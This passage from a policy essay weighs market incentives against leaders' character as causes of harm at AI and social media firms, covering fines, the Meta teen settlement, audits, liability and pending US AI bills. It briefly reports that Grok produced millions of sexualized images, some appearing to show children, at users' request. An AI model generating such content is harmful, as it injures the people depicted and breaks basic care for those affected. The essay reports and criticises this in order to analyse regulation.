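The retreat from promises to pause is the strongest evidence for shared incentives, because it happened under four leaders and four systems of control. The promises also depend on one another, since if each company will relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warned of this after finding that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors.

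Amodei says that other companies adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. If he is right, Anthropic's choice influenced its rivals, and the present similarity between companies partly reflects a leader's initiative. However, copying a document takes little effort, and governments soon began to ask companies for one.

Meta and xAI had the same grade in December 2025, and the race does not explain why they then moved in opposite directions. Part of the change may come from the grading, because for the first time xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents. But the experts also cited real failures, including reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Musk's priorities are a plausible cause, since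 he controls xAI and showed at Twitter that he will give up revenue for his convictions.

The companies' actions have also diverged from what they have written. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both made their promises to pause less binding, but in August only one of them paused. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July petition, which might have suggested the opposite outcome. The shock of the Hugging Face break-in seems to have mattered more than either company's culture.

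New rules will soon make similarities between companies harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If every company then has an auditor, that will show only that they obeyed the government. Leaders' priorities will be easier to see in how much they let auditors examine and whether they delay a release when an auditor objects.

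## What laws and company rules each view supports

People who blame incentives and people who blame leaders' character favour different remedies, but the remedies overlap. For example, a law that threatens a chief executive with prison also changes the executive's incentives.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will give up a harmful practice if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If p is the chance of punishment, F the fine and G the gain, a fine deters when

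pF > G.

According to internal documents Reuters obtained, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements that showed clear signs of fraud. If all of that was profit, a fine of $1 billion a year would still leave Meta $6 billion better off, even if Meta were sure to be fined. If the chance of punishment were 20%, the fine would have to exceed $35 billion, or 17% of Meta's 2025 revenue, to make the ads unprofitable on average.

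| Fine | Amount, on Meta's 2025 revenue | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed $1 billion | $1 billion | No chance is high enough |
| 6% of worldwide turnover, the European Union's maximum | $12.1 billion | 58% |
| 10% of worldwide revenue, the maximum under Britain's Online Safety Act | $20.1 billion | 35% |
| 17.4% of worldwide revenue | $35 billion | 20% |

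The table overstates the fine European regulators would need, because they only have to outweigh what Meta earns from such advertisements in Europe. Honest advertisers would also buy some of the space that fraudsters left. If they replaced half the revenue, a fine of $17.5 billion would be enough at a 20% chance of being fined. But Meta keeps earning while cases move slowly through the courts. If none of the revenue were replaced, the gain after five years would be $35 billion, and the fine would have to exceed $175 billion at the same 20% chance.

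Courts are unlikely to order a fine that large, so raising the chance of punishment is usually more practical than raising the fine. Taiwan did this when it threatened a fixed fine for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta complied.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, 2026, in the second week of a jury trial in Oakland, Meta settled with states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

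Meta must pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. Texas made a separate agreement worth up to $1 billion.

The fixed payments equal about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or 22 days of revenue. Spread over ten years, they come to 0.6% of that revenue a year. The delay also makes them cheaper. Ten equal payments, discounted at 4% a year, are worth $9.89 billion today, the same as the charge Meta recorded in its accounts. That charge hurt profit in the short run. On Xinhua's figures, third-quarter operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier, but would have risen 11% without the charge.

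Investors seemed relieved by the settlement, and Meta's shares were up about 2% that morning. The company had calculated that losing the trial could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible. Nobody has published what Meta earned from the disputed features, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement took away that gain.

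Meta owes the money however it behaves from now on, so the changes to its products may matter more. Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, lists these terms for users under 18:

- The apps stop after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Notifications are off by default at night and during school hours.
- Meta cannot show how many likes a minor's post has received.
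- Minors can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized.
- Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are banned for them.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can report to the attorneys general. An injunction also forbids Meta from misleading the public about its safety features. Both should raise the chance that someone catches a future violation.

Other beauty filters will be restricted for teenagers too, which partly reverses Zuckerberg's 2020 decision to reject a ban that nearly all the outside experts had supported. He was still in charge in 2026, so the change cannot be due to a new leader. He had objected to treating users paternalistically, and he kept part of that position, since adults can still use the filters.

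The states also tried to deal with competition, since a teenager who reaches Instagram's time limit can open TikTok. Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt age checks, a night-time block and a one-hour daily limit, and together pay a matching sum (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta would then pay more but lose fewer teenagers to its rivals. YouTube and TikTok would lose both money and teenage use, so they have little reason to agree unless they expect to lose in court.

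Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok face more than 3,000 injury claims from individuals and families, and about 1,300 from school districts. EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026) reports that in October a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. If that order stands, one small state will have won twice the August settlement's fixed payments to all the states. Managers who compare the profit from a harmful practice with the likely fine will have to use much larger figures than Meta's staff did in 2024.

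### Safeguards that followed legal pressure

Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, and Musk's xAI both added safeguards soon after lawsuits or official investigations.

| Legal pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: a Florida mother sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | The same day, it announces less suggestive content for minors and a reminder after an hour's use |
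| December 9, 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | On December 12, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| September 2025: the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry and more families sue | On October 29, Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |
| January 12 and 14, 2026: the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general investigate sexual images made with Grok | On January 14, X says it has blocked Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes |

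The dates suggest that legal pressure mattered, but they don't prove it was the only cause. A lawsuit over a child's death also brings bad publicity, and a company might respond to that alone. Character.AI said it had already added a message directing users to a suicide hotline. It also appointed a new chief executive four months before it announced the end of open-ended chats for minors. By its own count, minors were less than 10% of its users, so it had less to lose from this safeguard than a company that relied on teenagers.

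The xAI case is clearer because Musk was in charge throughout. Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs in late December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 9 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but let the company earn money from them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the broader restriction followed on January 14.

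A leader who ignores lost revenue may still respond to a legal threat. Musk refused to restore Twitter's old rules when advertisers cut its advertising revenue by about half, but he gave way within weeks over Grok's sexualized images of people, when governments could block Grok in whole countries. Perhaps he also found these images harder to defend than offensive opinions. The response was incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get such images from Grok in February.

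### Taxes, easier switching and Hitzig's proposals

Critics of advertising would rather change how platforms earn money than fine them for particular harms. Maryland adopted a tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates of up to 10% for the largest companies. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million.

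Such a tax doesn't directly give a platform a reason to remove harmful content. In the advertising section's example, the platform earned $100.00 if it kept the content and $96.90 if it removed it. A 50% tax would reduce these sums to $50.00 and $48.45, so the platform would still earn more by keeping the content. A tax at rate t multiplies both sums by 1 − t, so it can't change which is larger.

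The tax can still help because it cuts the platform's cost of removal from $3.10 to $1.55, so a smaller fine would change the decision. It may also lead the platform to switch to subscriptions, which would bring in $100 or more untaxed in the same example. But in the model by Liu and colleagues, some subscription platforms remove nothing. People who cannot afford a subscription would also lose a free service.

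Doctorow's argument about lost constraints supports rules that make it easier to leave a platform. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask for it, so a person can leave without losing touch with everyone who stays. Utah has passed a similar law for social media. In the earlier example, a platform would remove harmful content if doing so attracted more than 5.3% extra users, and easier switching makes a gain that large more likely. But easier switching won't help people harmed by a platform they don't use, and some users may leave for a platform that allows more abuse.

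Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its advertisements, suggested three other ways to fund free access to AI or limit how advertisers can use people's conversations.

Her first suggestion is a *cross-subsidy*, in which businesses that use AI for work once done by employees pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas. If half of OpenAI's revenue, at its rate in the second quarter of 2026, comes from businesses, a surcharge of about 22% on them would replace the $3 billion a year that advertising was bringing in after Cyber Monday. Businesses could avoid the surcharge by moving to Anthropic or Google, so the law would probably have to require every provider to charge it.

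Another option is to accept advertising but give an independent body binding authority over it. Hitzig wants a board of outside experts and users' representatives to decide which conversations a company may use to target advertisements. She points to German law, under which workers elect up to half the supervisory board of a large company. Hitzig's board could have stopped OpenAI from relaxing its rule on medical and legal questions, whatever Altman thought. It would need secure funding and legal backing to avoid being forced to back down, as OpenAI's directors were in 2023 after they fired Altman.

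Finally, a trust or cooperative could control users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health records and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. A trust could stop a chatbot company from selling advertisements based on private conversations, but not from making the chatbot flattering, because the company can do that no matter who controls the data.

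### Testing, audits and liability for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which manufacturers cannot sell without government approval. He wants outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Because every company would face the same tests, a careful company would lose less by delaying a release.

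In a letter of September 16, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

Audits can fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded a pollution limit, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Factory pollution is easier to measure than an AI model's honesty, but AI auditors would also be tempted to please a client who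 can replace them.

A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to look for problems that no auditor has thought of. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Ordinary liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that would leave $18 trillion of damage the company couldn't pay. The expected unpaid harm is $18 billion. If the weakness behind that risk is also likely to cause ten minor accidents, a court could add $1.8 billion to the damages for each. The company would then pay for the risk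 before any catastrophe happened. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by enormous factors.

### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main frontier AI bills proposed in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force.

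| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
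| Status | Revised from a bill of July 2026 | Announced December 3, 2026 | Discussion draft released December 2, 2026 |

The first version of FRONTIER had Republican sponsors and would have set national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

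SAFE AI comes closest to what the employees' petition asked for in July. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Companies that want to slow down but fear their rivals could then rely on the government to hold everyone to the same pace, at least within the United States. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and outsiders were testing a successor to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just over three months after the company announced that model's dangerous hacking abilities.

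Congress also has little time left. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help, since two of the three proposals have only Democratic sponsors. President Trump could still veto whatever passes.

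### Measures aimed at the people in charge

These bills barely address who runs the companies. People who worry about leaders' character can find a model in British banking. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve a bank's senior managers before they start work, judging their honesty, competence and finances. Each manager also has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can punish managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

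The case most like a hurried AI release is the bank TSB's 2018 move of its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

Fitness tests can catch executives with a record of dishonesty, but it is hard to judge fitness before such a record exists, as Jes Staley's case shows. Regulators approved him as chief executive of Barclays in 2015. Three years later they fined him for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but let him stay. In 2023 they decided to ban him from senior posts in finance for misleading them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, years after he had left the bank.

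At an AI company, an examiner would have trouble even establishing a leader's record. Former colleagues accuse Altman of lying, which he denies, and the investigators OpenAI hired left no written report. An examiner also couldn't properly test a leader's beliefs about the dangers of AI, though these may affect decisions as much as honesty does. And officials could abuse the power to approve leaders. Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and his administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism when officials block a model, and letting officials reject a chief executive would require even stronger ones.

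Britain's Online Safety Act relies more on personal liability. A senior manager can face up to two years in prison if the company withholds information from Ofcom and the manager fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers can also be prosecuted for allowing the company to defy certain child-protection orders.

Personal liability works by changing incentives, even when its supporters talk about punishing bad people. In the earlier stock option example, the chief executive had an even chance of gaining $30 per option from a hurried launch and lost nothing if it failed. If she had to repay more than $30 per option after a failure, the launch would no longer be worth the risk to her. Any successor with the same options would face the same calculation. A fine like Abarca's is trivial to a billionaire, though, and only prison or a ban on running the company is likely to deter one.

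A more direct remedy is to make leaders easier to remove. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing their shares. Under that rule, Zuckerberg would have lost his extra votes at Meta, which listed in 2012, in 2019, before he decided about the beauty filters or the Chinese advertisements. But shareholders don't bear most of the harm. In 2022, investors publicly pressed Meta to spend less on headsets. If shareholders could dismiss Zuckerberg, they might replace him with someone who removed even fewer profitable advertisements.

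Public officials can also remove leaders, though they sometimes accept a lesser penalty. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk over misleading posts about Tesla and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. He settled, giving up the chairmanship for three years but remaining chief executive.

Both views give reasons to protect whistleblowers. Protection lets staff report a dishonest leader, and it raises the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula. The states' case against Meta began with an investigation that followed newspaper reports based on Frances Haugen's documents, and Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified at the trial. California has protected staff who assess catastrophic risks at frontier AI companies since January 2026. Without such laws, contracts can keep people quiet. OpenAI told departing employees that they could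 lose valuable shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and dropped the practice in 2024 after Vox exposed it.

### Lobbying, concealment and foreign rivals

Anyone who thinks companies follow their incentives should expect them to lobby for weak rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders warn about AI's dangers.

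Anthropic has faced a similar charge. A draft federal bill it had circulated among lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Amodei had publicly called for binding tests and said that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals. The company helped pass state transparency laws, but those burden it less than a law that could block its models would.

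Lobbying is a reason to let states pass stronger laws, as all three bills would. A company that weakens one law must then lobby in other places too. Lobbying is a weaker reason to have no law at all, because the companies would then write all the rules themselves.

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose a company that never studies a harm has a 5% chance of a $10 billion fine, while one whose own researchers have documented the harm has a 30% chance. The research adds $2.5 billion to the expected penalty, so a company that doesn't intend to fix the problem is better off not studying it. In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

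Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to hide incidents by punishing concealment more heavily than the original fault. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system usually escape a penalty, so they have less reason to hide mistakes that others could learn from. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught hiding an incident and would then pay $1 billion, it will lose less on average by reporting the incident, as long as the fine for a reported incident is below $200 million. Auditors and protected whistleblowers raise the chance of being caught, so lawmakers can set a higher fine for reported incidents and still leave companies better off reporting them.

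Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, objected in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China won't. If only American companies had to slow down, a less careful Chinese company might take the lead, and the world could end up no safer.

The objection applies to some rules far more than others. A law against scam advertisements or sexual images of children can bind every company that serves the country's users, wherever its headquarters are, and the Meta settlement already includes terms meant to bring in TikTok. A government can also require tests of imported AI services before release, although it would struggle to stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model. But American officials cannot enforce limits on developing a model in a Chinese laboratory. A country that wanted such limits without falling behind would need a way to verify that others were keeping to them,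 which the July petitioners asked Washington to help build.
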